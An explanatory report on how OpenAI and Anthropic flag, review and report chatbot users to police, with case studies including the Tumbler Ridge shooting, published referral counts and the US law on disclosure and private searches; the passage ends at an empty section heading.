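# Escalating Surveillance of Flagged AI Conversations: Privacy Costs, Deterrence and Displacement

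## What happens when an AI company flags a conversation?

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), scan what users write. When an automated system finds something that may break the company's rules or signal danger, it marks, or flags, the conversation or account. Escalation is the move from a flag to a more intrusive step. Staff or contractors may read the conversation (human review). The company may ask the user to prove their identity, or it may ban them. In rare cases, it reports the user to police or another authority on its own initiative, which is called a referral.

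Banks have reported suspicious customers for decades, and online platforms have long scanned images. AI companies use similar methods on a new kind of material. People share their crime novels, medical fears and grudges with chatbots, often because they would rather not share them with another person, and a company that wants to find the rare dangerous user has to search through all of it.

Escalation can go wrong in several ways. It can target a false positive, which is a person or conversation wrongly flagged as dangerous. It can have a chilling effect, where people avoid lawful speech or inquiry for fear of being watched or punished. It can also cause displacement, where people move an activity to another place, tool or method after controls tighten. For chatbot users, the obvious destination is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer seeing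 how it is used.

These effects belong in one assessment because they all depend on how much suspicion a company requires before it acts. A company that requires less will catch more dangerous users, but it will also review, ban and report more harmless ones. Unpublished's *Why Forcing AI Companies to Report Violent Threats Might Be a Mistake*, an essay against a legal duty to report, argues that police would have to sort true threats from false ones, and that users who thought any remark might bring a police report would change their conversations or give them up. Some of those users might switch to an open-weight model, and so might some of the dangerous ones. If the dangerous users leave faster, they will make up a smaller share of those who remain, and a larger share of the flags will be false. The assessment therefore needs to cover false flags, frightened users and users who leave,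 as well as correct police reports and any attacks they prevent.

### Automated detection

Suppose a ChatGPT user writes that he keeps thinking about how to get a rifle past the front desk of his old office. He may be plotting a thriller, venting after a dismissal, or planning a murder. Automated tools, not people, analyze the message first. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on April 28, lists these tools. Classifiers are models that sort text into categories, such as threat and no threat. Reasoning models work through a text in steps before reaching a verdict. Hash matching turns a file into a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known illegal files. A blocklist is a list of forbidden items. Hashes and blocklists catch only what somebody has already cataloged, so classifiers and reasoning models have to assess a newly written sentence about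 a rifle.

Anthropic works in much the same way. Its classifiers are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect one type of violation each, and several can run at once during a conversation, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). The company also uses an older technique, hash matching, to compare uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. Hash matching still produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). No comparable technique exists for threats, because there is no database of sentences written only by people who go on to kill.

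OpenAI says that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several, and that it has improved ChatGPT's ability to recognize them. Earlier chats could make the man with the rifle seem less dangerous if they were about chapter structure, or more dangerous if they were about his former manager.

A flag also affects how long the company keeps a conversation. When a Claude user on a consumer plan deletes an ordinary chat, Anthropic removes it from its back-end storage within 30 days. If its automated systems have flagged the chat as a violation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows it to keep the user's inputs and Claude's outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. The automated flag triggers this longer retention without a reviewer's confirmation, and Anthropic mentions no earlier deletion if the flag turns out to be mistaken.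 The company may also keep chats beyond two years for as long as it needs them to combat violations.

Users can opt out of letting Anthropic train its models on their chats, but the opt-out does not cover conversations flagged for safety review. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the company may use those conversations to improve its detection of violations, including by training models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its rules. OpenAI is less specific about storage and gives no retention period for flagged conversations in either its April account or *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), its general page on enforcement.

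### Human review

At OpenAI, a flagged conversation goes to trained reviewers, who see the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behavior over time. OpenAI says that it limits their access to user information and that they work inside secure systems under confidentiality rules. It says it uses people because automated systems can detect a signal of concern without fully capturing intent. The reviewer then decides whether the user has broken a rule, whether the user may carry out an act of violence, whether the case needs a closer look, or whether to dismiss it or give it low priority.

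A reviewer needs context to clear an innocent person, and to learn that the man is a novelist, the reviewer has to read material that no system flagged. A person flagged by mistake therefore loses privacy even when the reviewer reaches the right answer, and may well lose more in a careful review than in a careless one. The man will probably never learn of the review. OpenAI mentions notifying users when it takes enforcement action against them, but it doesn't promise to notify someone whose conversation a reviewer has read and dismissed.

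Anthropic has described its review controls in most detail for business customers with zero data retention contracts, under which it did not keep their prompts and outputs. On June 9, 2026, it began requiring 30 days of retention from these customers for its most capable models, the Mythos class, saying that some attacks show up only across many requests. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, employees may open a conversation only if it has been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. A small group of approved reviewers reads the conversations using tools that prevent copying or export, and a log they cannot alter records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

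Anthropic has since loosened the arrangement by letting enterprise customers keep prompts and responses on their own servers, Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 23 in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. The article on Mythos-class models addresses only organizations with zero-retention contracts, so people with consumer accounts cannot assume that its assurances about logs and approved reviewers apply to them.

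### Dismissal, warning, identity check or ban

If the reviewer finds a violation, the consequences usually stay between the company and the user. OpenAI can warn him, limit his access or end it, depending on the severity of the violation, any earlier ones and its legal obligations. For a bannable offense, it aims to cut off access at once. It may also ban his other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones. The company says it "may notify" a user of its action and its reasons, but does not promise to. He can appeal the decision.

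Anthropic has a similar range of measures and a low formal bar for using them. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, allows it to warn a user, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access, if it suspects that they may have broken the rules. As an intermediate step, Anthropic may ask some users for a government identity document and a selfie. This applies to a small group whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned, according to a spokesperson cited in SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

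Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Roughly one appeal in ten succeeded, but this is not the error rate of all bans, because there were only about 35 appeals for every 1,000 bans. People who did not appeal may have been guilty, indifferent, or able to open another account. Anthropic also bans people for breaching its commercial terms and for using Claude from unsupported regions, as well as for dangerous requests, so the total should not be read as a count of people who seemed dangerous.

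### When the company contacts someone else

In a few cases, OpenAI's reviewers see signs of potentially serious real-world harm. The company then investigates more closely and rates the overall risk against what it calls structured criteria, consulting mental health and behavioral experts in difficult cases. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others," it notifies the police.

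After a February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, it emerged that OpenAI had earlier banned the attacker's account without alerting the authorities. The standard the company had applied, as quoted by michaelgeist.ca (2026), was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others." The April account leaves out "serious physical" and adds that the criteria are flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without naming a target, a means and a time. The change in wording doesn't show whether OpenAI now refers more cases, but flexible criteria do make the decision depend less on a checklist and more on the judgment of the people who make it.

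OpenAI handles the risk of suicide or self-harm through a separate process that does not include notifying the police. ChatGPT shows local crisis lines, encourages users to reach a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency help. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's and reviewers see possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parent, sharing only what the parent needs to support the child's safety. In April it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact for the same purpose.

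The April account gives only a brief rationale, that in sensitive cases the company may contact those "best positioned to help." This is a reasonable explanation for the difference. ChatGPT can speak directly to a person at risk of suicide, and a relative can often do more for him than an armed officer. The possible victim of a shooting is not in the conversation and does not know about the threat, and ChatGPT can speak only to the person making it. Someone who plans to die while attacking others fits both cases, and OpenAI's rule on harm to others would then apply.

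Anthropic's published rule on disclosure is broader. Its consumer privacy policy, effective July 8, 2026, allows it to share personal data with police, other authorities or other third parties when it has a "good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary" for one of several purposes. These include preventing serious harm to a person or property, addressing fraud or other illegal activity, enforcing Anthropic's own terms and complying with the law. The clause does not require the harm to be imminent.

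This was only partly new. A side-by-side comparison by the tracking service ConductAtlas shows that, since January at the latest, the policy had let Anthropic disclose data if it determined that this was necessary to protect anyone's health and safety. The July version explicitly mentions law enforcement and adds harm to property and illegal activity in general. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the edit as clarifying when the company may share data. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), Anthropic changed the policy again on September 12, so the quoted good-faith clause is from the July version.

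This clause covers what Anthropic may do with a flagged conversation and gives little indication of what it will do, so it would be unfair to conclude from a comparison with OpenAI's "imminent and credible" that Anthropic reports people more readily. OpenAI was describing its practice to the public, whereas Anthropic's clause is in a privacy policy, where lawyers tend to reserve more legal permissions than a company expects to use.

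### Referrals and government demands

The company initiates a referral, while the government initiates a warrant or subpoena and the company responds. News coverage can easily confuse the two because the police end up with a chat log either way, but the safeguards differ considerably.

Technology companies in the United States generally may not reveal users' private conversations to third parties, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026). OpenAI (2026), in its policy on government requests for user data, therefore asks US agencies for a warrant or its equivalent before it hands over the content of conversations. For other data, such as account details, a subpoena or court order may be enough. Agencies can also ask OpenAI to preserve data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they obtain the legal papers. The main exception relevant here is an emergency,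 when OpenAI may disclose data without legal papers if it believes in good faith that there is a danger of death or serious physical injury and that the data is necessary to prevent it.

The clearest difference between a government demand and a company's own referral is whether the company promises to tell the user. OpenAI commits to telling a user about a government demand before it complies, unless the law forbids this or there are exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency. Anthropic makes a similar commitment in its reports on government requests. Neither commitment covers a referral that the company itself decides to make, so a user whose data police seek with a warrant has a better claim to be told than a user whom the company reports unasked. Silence makes sense while an attack may be hours away, but it is harder to justify once the police have visited and found nothing.

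Both companies count the demands they receive. OpenAI's latest figures, in *Trust & transparency*, cover the first half of 2026, and Anthropic's latest report covers the second half of 2025.

| Type of request | OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Content, such as prompts and responses | 146 | 2 (Anthropic provided data in both) |
| Non-content, such as a name or email address | 620 | 20 (Anthropic provided data in 7) |
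| Emergency | 28 | 0 |
| Preservation of data | no figure | 7 |

These figures exclude US national security demands, which Anthropic reports only as a range, between 0 and 99 for all of 2024. The two columns cover different periods and user bases, so the gap between them does not show that police trust one company more or that its users behave better. The figures do show that governments seldom make requests. OpenAI received 794 requests of the three kinds in six months, and in the same period it sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, NCMEC's clearinghouse for online child sexual exploitation. For child sexual exploitation at least, OpenAI sends out far more information on its own initiative than at governments' request.

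### What the companies do not publish

The general stages of the process are public, but the points at which a case moves from one to the next are not. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a research professor at George Washington University, and Michael Moreno, a former researcher there, took up this problem in *AI Accomplices? How Three Chatbot Developers Approach Violent Content*, which examines what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta tell the public on their websites and elsewhere. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published the paper on November 23, 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, discusses it alongside two cases in which Anthropic went to the police. He complains that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do but not who decides, how fast, against what threshold, or what happens to conversations that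 fall below it.

Brinsa overstates the last point a little, since the retention periods for flagged chats are public. He seems to be right about the threshold, and much the same holds for OpenAI, which the CIGI paper does not cover. OpenAI's April account gives the order of the steps and the phrase "imminent and credible," but not the score at which a classifier raises a flag, the structured criteria, the number of conversations that people read, the share they dismiss, or how often reviewers get it wrong. Without such figures, an outsider cannot calculate the system's positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are truly dangerous. European law requires companies to publish some figures, but Anthropic's report under the EU's Digital Services Act covers only the Claude.ai features that fall within the act.

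Companies have a good reason to keep their thresholds, and perhaps their criteria, secret, because a user who knows exactly what triggers a flag can avoid it. That doesn't justify withholding error rates, which would not help anyone evade detection, or keeping the details from a regulator who could examine them in confidence. Canada had no such regulator when the Tumbler Ridge case came to light. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, no Canadian authority knew of the companies' protocols or had the power to scrutinize the decisions made under them.

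## What has happened when companies did or did not call the police?

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI noticed a dangerous user, debated calling the police and decided against it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported some users, and a few of those reports have become public through police documents, the courts or the people concerned.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, an automated review at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT user's messages that referred to gun violence. Employees discussed alerting the Canadian police but decided not to, and banned the account for misusing the company's models "in furtherance of violent activities." These details come from BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, which draws partly on Wall Street Journal reporting. On February 10, 2026, about eight months after the ban, the user attacked people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British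 Columbia. Police alleged that she killed eight people and injured about 25 before taking her own life, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). She was 18 at the time of the attack, so she may have been a minor when OpenAI banned her account.

The software had flagged the right person, and employees took the flag seriously enough to argue about it. More scanning would therefore not have changed the outcome, but a lower threshold for referral might have. OpenAI's rule at the time was to refer a user to police only when reviewers saw an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The attack was still eight months away, so the reviewers may well have applied that rule correctly. The imminence requirement excludes people who are only beginning to think about violence. Police would have the most time to intervene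 with these people, but most of them will probably never attack anyone, and reporting them all would lead to many needless police visits.

The ban seems to have achieved little. It cut off one account without alerting anyone who could have visited her or asked about guns in the house, and OpenAI disclosed after the shooting that she had opened a second account. The company contacted the force investigating the attack, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), only after the shooting.

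Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that OpenAI's approach "sounds quite reasonable" from what he had heard, although in hindsight a report would have been better. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, said that services like ChatGPT hold a vast amount of material that could suggest some kind of harm, including from people with mental health problems, and that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of it. His objection is stronger against reporting every disturbing conversation than it is in this case, because OpenAI had already picked out this account, debated it and banned it for furthering violence. The burden of referring all such accounts depends on how many there were, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

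The answer also depends on what she wrote. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, she relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting. When BetaKit covered the case in February, however, OpenAI had not given her chat logs to the Canadian government or the public. The reviewers misjudged the June messages if they contained a plan, but if they contained violent scenes and no plan, the reviewers followed a rule that was not designed for someone like her. It is also unclear whether a referral would have saved anyone, since the police would have had to find grounds to act in the summer of 2025 and their intervention would have had to remain effective until the following February.

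Within days of the disclosure, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa. He said afterwards that they had brought no substantial new safety measures. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, warned that the government would make changes itself if the company did not do so very quickly. In a letter to Solomon later that week, OpenAI promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and more flexible criteria for referring accounts to police. It said that under the new criteria it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April, and lawsuits and bills followed.

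OpenAI's statement about the June account is of limited value because a company can always write a rule that catches a past case, and any company would want to catch the one that embarrassed it. It is harder to determine how many accounts belonging to people who never hurt anyone would also have been sent to the police under the same rule. OpenAI had warned that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families and may raise privacy concerns.

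### Threats against Anthropic

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a man told Claude he had bought an AR-15 semiautomatic rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned his account. The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, obtained the police report, and *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* summarizes its coverage. The man told the Standard he had been joking. As of September 4, police had not arrested or charged him.

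An Anthropic spokesperson told the Standard that the safeguards process had worked as intended. Nearly four days passed between the message and the call to the police, though The American Prospect, a left-leaning political magazine, describes the company as fast to call them. Four days is a long time if Anthropic believed a man with a rifle was about to come to its offices. The conversation may have waited over the weekend for a reviewer, or a reviewer may have read it early and not thought it urgent. The second explanation would fit Anthropic's privacy policy, which does not require a danger to be imminent before the company discloses data.

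Anthropic told the officers that the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic," as quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site. According to The American Prospect, the company refused to show the police his messages, citing an internal policy. Withholding a transcript protects some of the user's privacy, but in this case it may have hurt him. The police could not judge whether the messages sounded like a joke, and the company's summary was more sweeping than the reported threat against Amodei. A user whose words were harmless in context is better off if officers read them rather than a paraphrase by the people who were worried enough to call.

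Anthropic was also the target of the threat. A company has some reason to be cautious about reporting a threat against somebody else, because a mistaken report loses it a customer and brings bad publicity. When the threat is against its own staff, it has strong reason to want the police involved, and it alone holds the evidence it is judging. Anthropic did have some grounds for fear. A few days later, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Standard relayed, guards in the company's lobby had to stop a man who said that an executive would be killed.

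Anthropic may use sources other than chats. It told the Journal in July that it tracks concerning behavior over time through a "person-of-interest process," and the Journal reported that the company's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to police. Common Dreams, following the Prospect, likens this to "pre-crime," the fictional policing of offenses that nobody has yet committed. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a threat to kill someone can itself be a crime. Employers also have good reason to track people who threaten their staff, although few can read what those people write in private.

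In a later case, a man in South Korea threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a conversation with Claude, and the company passed his messages and user data to the FBI. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (December 3, 2026) reports that South Korean police visited him and found no dangerous materials. Whatever policy Anthropic cited in San Francisco evidently did not rule out disclosure in every case.

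### The Florida "diary"

The Florida case began about six weeks after the San Francisco threat. At 5:10 a.m. one Saturday, a 30-year-old woman from Bonita Springs wrote to Claude that she would shoot up the Lee County Sheriff's Office. About 20 hours later, she wrote that she had a new gun. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* takes these times from press accounts of her arrest report. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, and a review team read them because they were so severe. The company judged the threat credible and reported it. Deputies arrested her at home, according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), and the case was in the news by October 5. Wilkins reports that she is charged with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony in Florida.

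The sheriff, Carmine Marceno, said that she admitted to using Claude like a diary. This is nearly the opposite of the San Francisco man's excuse. By saying he was joking, he implied that he did not mean what he wrote, whereas people often mean what they write in a diary, which they don't expect anyone to read. If the woman did not know that Anthropic's employees could read her chats, as Wilkins suggests, she was probably not trying to frighten the sheriff's office. That makes her less like someone who phones in a threat, but no less likely to act, because she had little reason to exaggerate if she thought nobody would read her chats.

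Company reviewers can read the earlier conversations for signs of fiction, anger or planning, but they cannot find out whether there is a new gun. Police can, and they may also know whether the person has a history of violence or a dispute with the people she has named. The case for a referral is strongest when a message contains a claim that police can check and the company cannot. The second message in the Florida case contained such a claim. It is less clear that checking it required an arrest and a felony charge, but that decision was the sheriff's, not Anthropic's. Once a company has made a referral, it has little control over what the authorities do with it.

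### The farmer in Brazil

Authorities in Brazil held a 36-year-old farmer from the state of Espírito Santo for 54 days after a report from OpenAI. Investigators accuse him of using ChatGPT over about two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son. The state police said he wrote that he meant to hire a gunman and also mentioned attacks on schools, churches and public authorities, Oliveira (2026) reported in the newspaper Correio Braziliense. Investigators said that he, too, used the chatbot as a kind of diary, and that he planned the killing for June 20, 2026. He allegedly wanted to avoid paying child support, according to Diário do Nordeste's *ChatGPT* (2026).

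*Cómo ChatGPT detectó el plan de un padre para matar* (Da Ré, 2026) describes the usual automated detection and human review. OpenAI then gave its information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. State police arrested the man in a rural area on June 19. If he meant to keep to the date in his messages, the arrest came one day before he would have acted. It is hard to say whether OpenAI acted quickly, because the messages may have become specific only near the end of the two months, or the company may have noticed them late.

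A judge or prosecutor in Espírito Santo would have to rely on evidence that a foreign company had selected and two governments had passed on. The man's lawyer says his client is not guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, takes this objection from a Kyrgyz news site that cites the BBC, so details of the argument may have been lost or changed.

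If the lawyer is right about the facts, the objection is serious. The missing replies could show that ChatGPT had asked the man to continue a story, or that it had introduced an idea he then accepted. A message such as "yes, next Saturday" is hard to interpret without the message it answers. The replies could also hurt the defense, for instance if ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help and he went on planning. Either way, the court would know more with them. There is no obvious privacy reason to leave them out once the company has handed over the user's own words, which are more private. But OpenAI has its own interest in the replies, since they would show how its product responded to a man who talked of killing a child.

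The authorities released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. His release is not an acquittal, and the conditions suggest that the authorities still thought the boy might be in danger. But if he is innocent, he spent almost eight weeks in custody and lost contact with his son because of the report.

### From dozens of referrals a year to hundreds in a quarter

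Until recently, OpenAI referred few violence-related cases to the police, about 15 to 30 in a year by one reported figure. On October 30, 2026, it disclosed more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter alone. At that rate, it would make more than 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many as before.

The company did not explain the increase, which has several plausible causes. OpenAI had loosened its criteria after Tumbler Ridge, and it says it has become better at recognizing danger that emerges only over a long conversation. ChatGPT may also have had more users, and more of them may have typed threats to test what would happen. The total does not show whether the added cases came from a lower threshold or from better detection of conversations that would always have met it, and the difference matters for innocent people. Cases added by a lower threshold will on average be weaker than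 those the company would have reported before, while cases added by better detection may be just as strong.

OpenAI's employees have disagreed about how readily to report users, according to a Wall Street Journal article in May 2026, which appeared after the disclosure about Tumbler Ridge and before the publication of the new total. The June 2025 debate over the Tumbler Ridge account shows why such disputes are hard to settle by examining the evidence more closely. Two employees can read the same messages, agree that an attack is unlikely, and still disagree about whether a small chance of several deaths justifies sending armed officers to the home of someone who has probably done nothing. A company that leaves this to individual judgment will treat similar users differently, depending on which employees decide. Since February, employees who favor reporting more users can also cite eight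 deaths. Nobody compiles a comparable list of people harmed by needless police visits for those who favor reporting fewer to cite.

OpenAI says that its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots." As Rijo notes, the company gave no breakdown by country, agency or type of threat, no count of arrests or charges, and no comparison with an earlier quarter. It supported the claim with links to two news reports. One was about the Brazilian farmer, who denies the accusation. The other was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida.

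The South Palm Beach case appears to involve a 25-year-old former financial analyst who told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. He recorded a detailed plan that included places she frequented, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, according to Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*, and a court later sentenced him to eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring. This is the clearest success among the public cases, because he named a victim and a deadline and the case led to a sentence, not just an arrest. The monitoring may also protect the woman for some time.

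However, both examples are weak evidence about the third quarter because they came before it. The man in Florida wrote his threats in March, and Brazilian police arrested the farmer in June. OpenAI may have had good reasons not to discuss newer cases that were still under investigation. The two cases are evidence that some earlier referrals led to action, but they don't show whether the much larger number made since then have been as effective.

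### Why the cases do not give an error rate

The public cases can't show what share of the people whom AI companies report are dangerous, or what share of dangerous people the companies fail to report. The first share is hard to estimate because outcomes are rarely published. Suppose, generously, that both of OpenAI's examples were correct and came from a group of 200 referrals. With no information about the other 198, the share of correct referrals could be anywhere from 1 to 100 percent. OpenAI has promised a regular safety report from early 2027, but has not listed the figures it will contain.

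Even a complete list of outcomes would be difficult to interpret, because a prevented attack can look exactly like a false alarm. The police would have found much the same thing whether the man in San Francisco was joking or was serious and lost his nerve when he realized they knew about him. The South Korean search is also inconclusive. Finding no dangerous materials makes an attack less likely, but a person can make a sincere threat before acquiring any.

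Arrests and convictions do not show whether a user would have carried out an attack. A court may be able to convict the woman in Florida of making a written threat without finding that she would have gone to the sheriff's office with a gun. The former analyst's sentence shows that he committed a crime, but not that he would have killed his ex-girlfriend. Anyone calculating an error rate has to decide whether a correct referral is one in which the user wrote the words, meant them or would have acted on them. The share of correct referrals will be highest by the first standard, which companies will be tempted to use, and lowest by the last. Only the last measures how many attacks the referrals prevented, but nobody can directly observe whether a user would have acted.

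The cases that reach the press are also unrepresentative. Journalists have more reason to cover a massacre, a threat to a famous executive or a father accused of plotting to kill his son than a visit in which two officers talk to a tired student and leave, and the student has good reason not to call them. The San Francisco case is unusual because a news site obtained the police report and reached the man, who could then give his side. The number of cases is uncertain too. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* counts two reports by Anthropic to police within six weeks, whereas Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to a Tom's Hardware article that counts at least three such conversations since August. Both counts may be far too low if, as The American Prospect reports, Anthropic now routinely alerts police departments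 across the country to threats.

The selection works in the other direction for cases that companies do not report. The public knows about the account that OpenAI banned in June 2025 because its owner killed eight people. If OpenAI banned 50 other accounts that month for similar messages and their owners did nothing, those accounts would not have made the news, and the decision not to call the police would have been right 50 times out of 51. If there was only one other such account, the decision would have been right half the time. Because attackers are so rare, the number of harmless accounts in that group matters a great deal, and only OpenAI can count them.

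## What does the law allow or require companies to report?

OpenAI does not seem to have broken any reporting statute when it banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025 without calling the police. US federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material. It allows them to report a threat to someone's life but doesn't require it. Victims' families are suing OpenAI in California anyway. Canada's Parliament is considering a bill that would regulate chatbots but would not require companies to report anyone to the police.

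### Emergency disclosure in the United States

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prohibits companies that carry or store the public's electronic messages from disclosing their contents. One exception, 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8), lets a company give messages to a governmental entity if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. A similar clause covers account records. The company may act on its own initiative or at the request of the police, but the police cannot use the clause to compel disclosure.

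OpenAI's old "imminent and credible" standard closely resembles this exception. Its newer criteria also cover users whose threats are less specific, and it is harder to argue that those cases require disclosure without delay. However, the act requires only that the company believe this in good faith, even if it turns out to be wrong.

The exception does not on its face cover disclosures made directly to foreign police such as the RCMP, because the act defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local agency in the United States. This may be why OpenAI sent its information about the Brazilian farmer to the FBI. To send conversations directly to Canadian police, the company may need another legal basis, such as the consent users give when they accept its terms.

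All of this assumes that the act covers chatbots, which is doubtful. Congress had in mind businesses that let people send messages to each other and businesses that store or process data for customers. A ChatGPT user writes to OpenAI's own system, so OpenAI is arguably the recipient of the message rather than its carrier, and the act lets a recipient consent to disclosure. The rule for storage and processing companies applies only if the company has no authority to access the contents for other purposes. An AI company that reserves the right to train models on chats may well fall outside that rule.

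On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in Northern California found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She was deciding whether chat logs should stay sealed, which OpenAI had to justify. Another court that hears a fuller argument could still decide that the act covers chatbots.

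If the act did not apply, companies would be freer to report users. They would not need the emergency exception and would be limited mainly by their own privacy policies and other privacy and consumer laws. The breadth of Anthropic's policy, which in its July version allowed disclosure to prevent serious harm to property, would matter a great deal. Users would also lose the act's rules on how police may demand stored messages and would have to rely on the Constitution.

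Companies have less choice about child sexual abuse material. Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, a provider with actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. A large provider that knowingly and willfully fails to do so faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. The statute expressly does not require providers to monitor users or search for the material. It also uses the Stored Communications Act's definitions of a provider, so the doubt about ChatGPT applies to this duty too, although AI companies still file large numbers of reports.

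### Why Congress requires reports but not searches

The law punishes a company for failing to report what it finds but leaves it free not to look. This is largely because of the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. Police usually need a warrant to read someone's private messages, but a private company that searches for its own reasons does not, and it can give the police what it finds.

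The police may then examine what the company has already seen. The Supreme Court applied this private search doctrine in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), in which FedEx employees had opened a damaged package and found white powder. Federal agents could look inside again without a warrant because the employees had already exposed the contents. The police generally need a warrant, or an exception to the warrant requirement, to search further than the private party did.

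The doctrine does not apply if the government is responsible for the search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railroads as government searches. It did so even for tests that federal rules authorized but did not require, because the government had removed the legal barriers to them and made plain that it wanted the results. The Court upheld the testing on railroad safety grounds, but a government search of private conversations would be much harder to justify.

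A law that ordered chatbot companies to scan for threats could therefore turn them into agents of the state. Each scan would then be a warrantless government search of people nobody suspected, and a court could exclude the resulting evidence. The law might help identify more dangerous people but make them harder to convict. *Skinner* also suggests that legislators would still risk this problem if they didn't explicitly require scanning but penalized companies for every threat they missed. Section 2258A avoids the problem by letting companies decide whether to search, and federal courts have generally treated scanning by email and social media companies as private.

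Even when a company's search is private, the authorities can run into legal trouble if they look at more than the company did. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's hash-matching software stopped an email because one of its four attached images matched a known illegal file. AOL forwarded the whole email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened the message and all four attachments. In an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was a governmental entity or at least the government's agent. It also held that NCMEC had gone beyond AOL's search by opening the email and the other three attachments. Ackerman still lost, because the courts later found that the investigators had acted in good faith.

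In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four of Wilson's email attachments to images that Google employees had previously classified as child sexual abuse material. Google reported the files without any employee opening them, and NCMEC forwarded them unopened to investigators in San Diego. An officer there looked at the images without a warrant and described them in his applications for search warrants. The Ninth Circuit overturned Wilson's conviction, ruling that the private search doctrine did not cover the officer's search because he had learned more from the images than Google had told him.

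Google could have avoided this result by having an employee open the four files first. The officer would then have repeated a private search instead of expanding it. *Wilson* therefore gives companies a reason to have staff look at flagged material before reporting it, if they want police to be able to use it quickly.

That reason seems even stronger for chatbot conversations. A hash match identifies a known image almost exactly, and the Ninth Circuit still did not treat it as equivalent to viewing the image. A classifier's flag that a new conversation is probably threatening reveals much less about what the user wrote. A cautious company would have its reviewers read every passage it planned to send. This gives the user a human check before the police become involved, but it also means that strangers read more of the conversation.

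*Wilson* has limits. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have allowed police to open files after a hash match, so the result depends on where prosecutors bring the case. Courts also have not settled how much privacy chatbot users can expect under the Fourth Amendment after accepting terms that allow monitoring. The usual remedy for a violation is to exclude the evidence from trial. If a message describes a school shooting planned for that morning, police can rely on a separate emergency exception and go to the school. The doctrine matters most in slower cases, where police have time to get a warrant.

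### Can a court create a duty to report threats?

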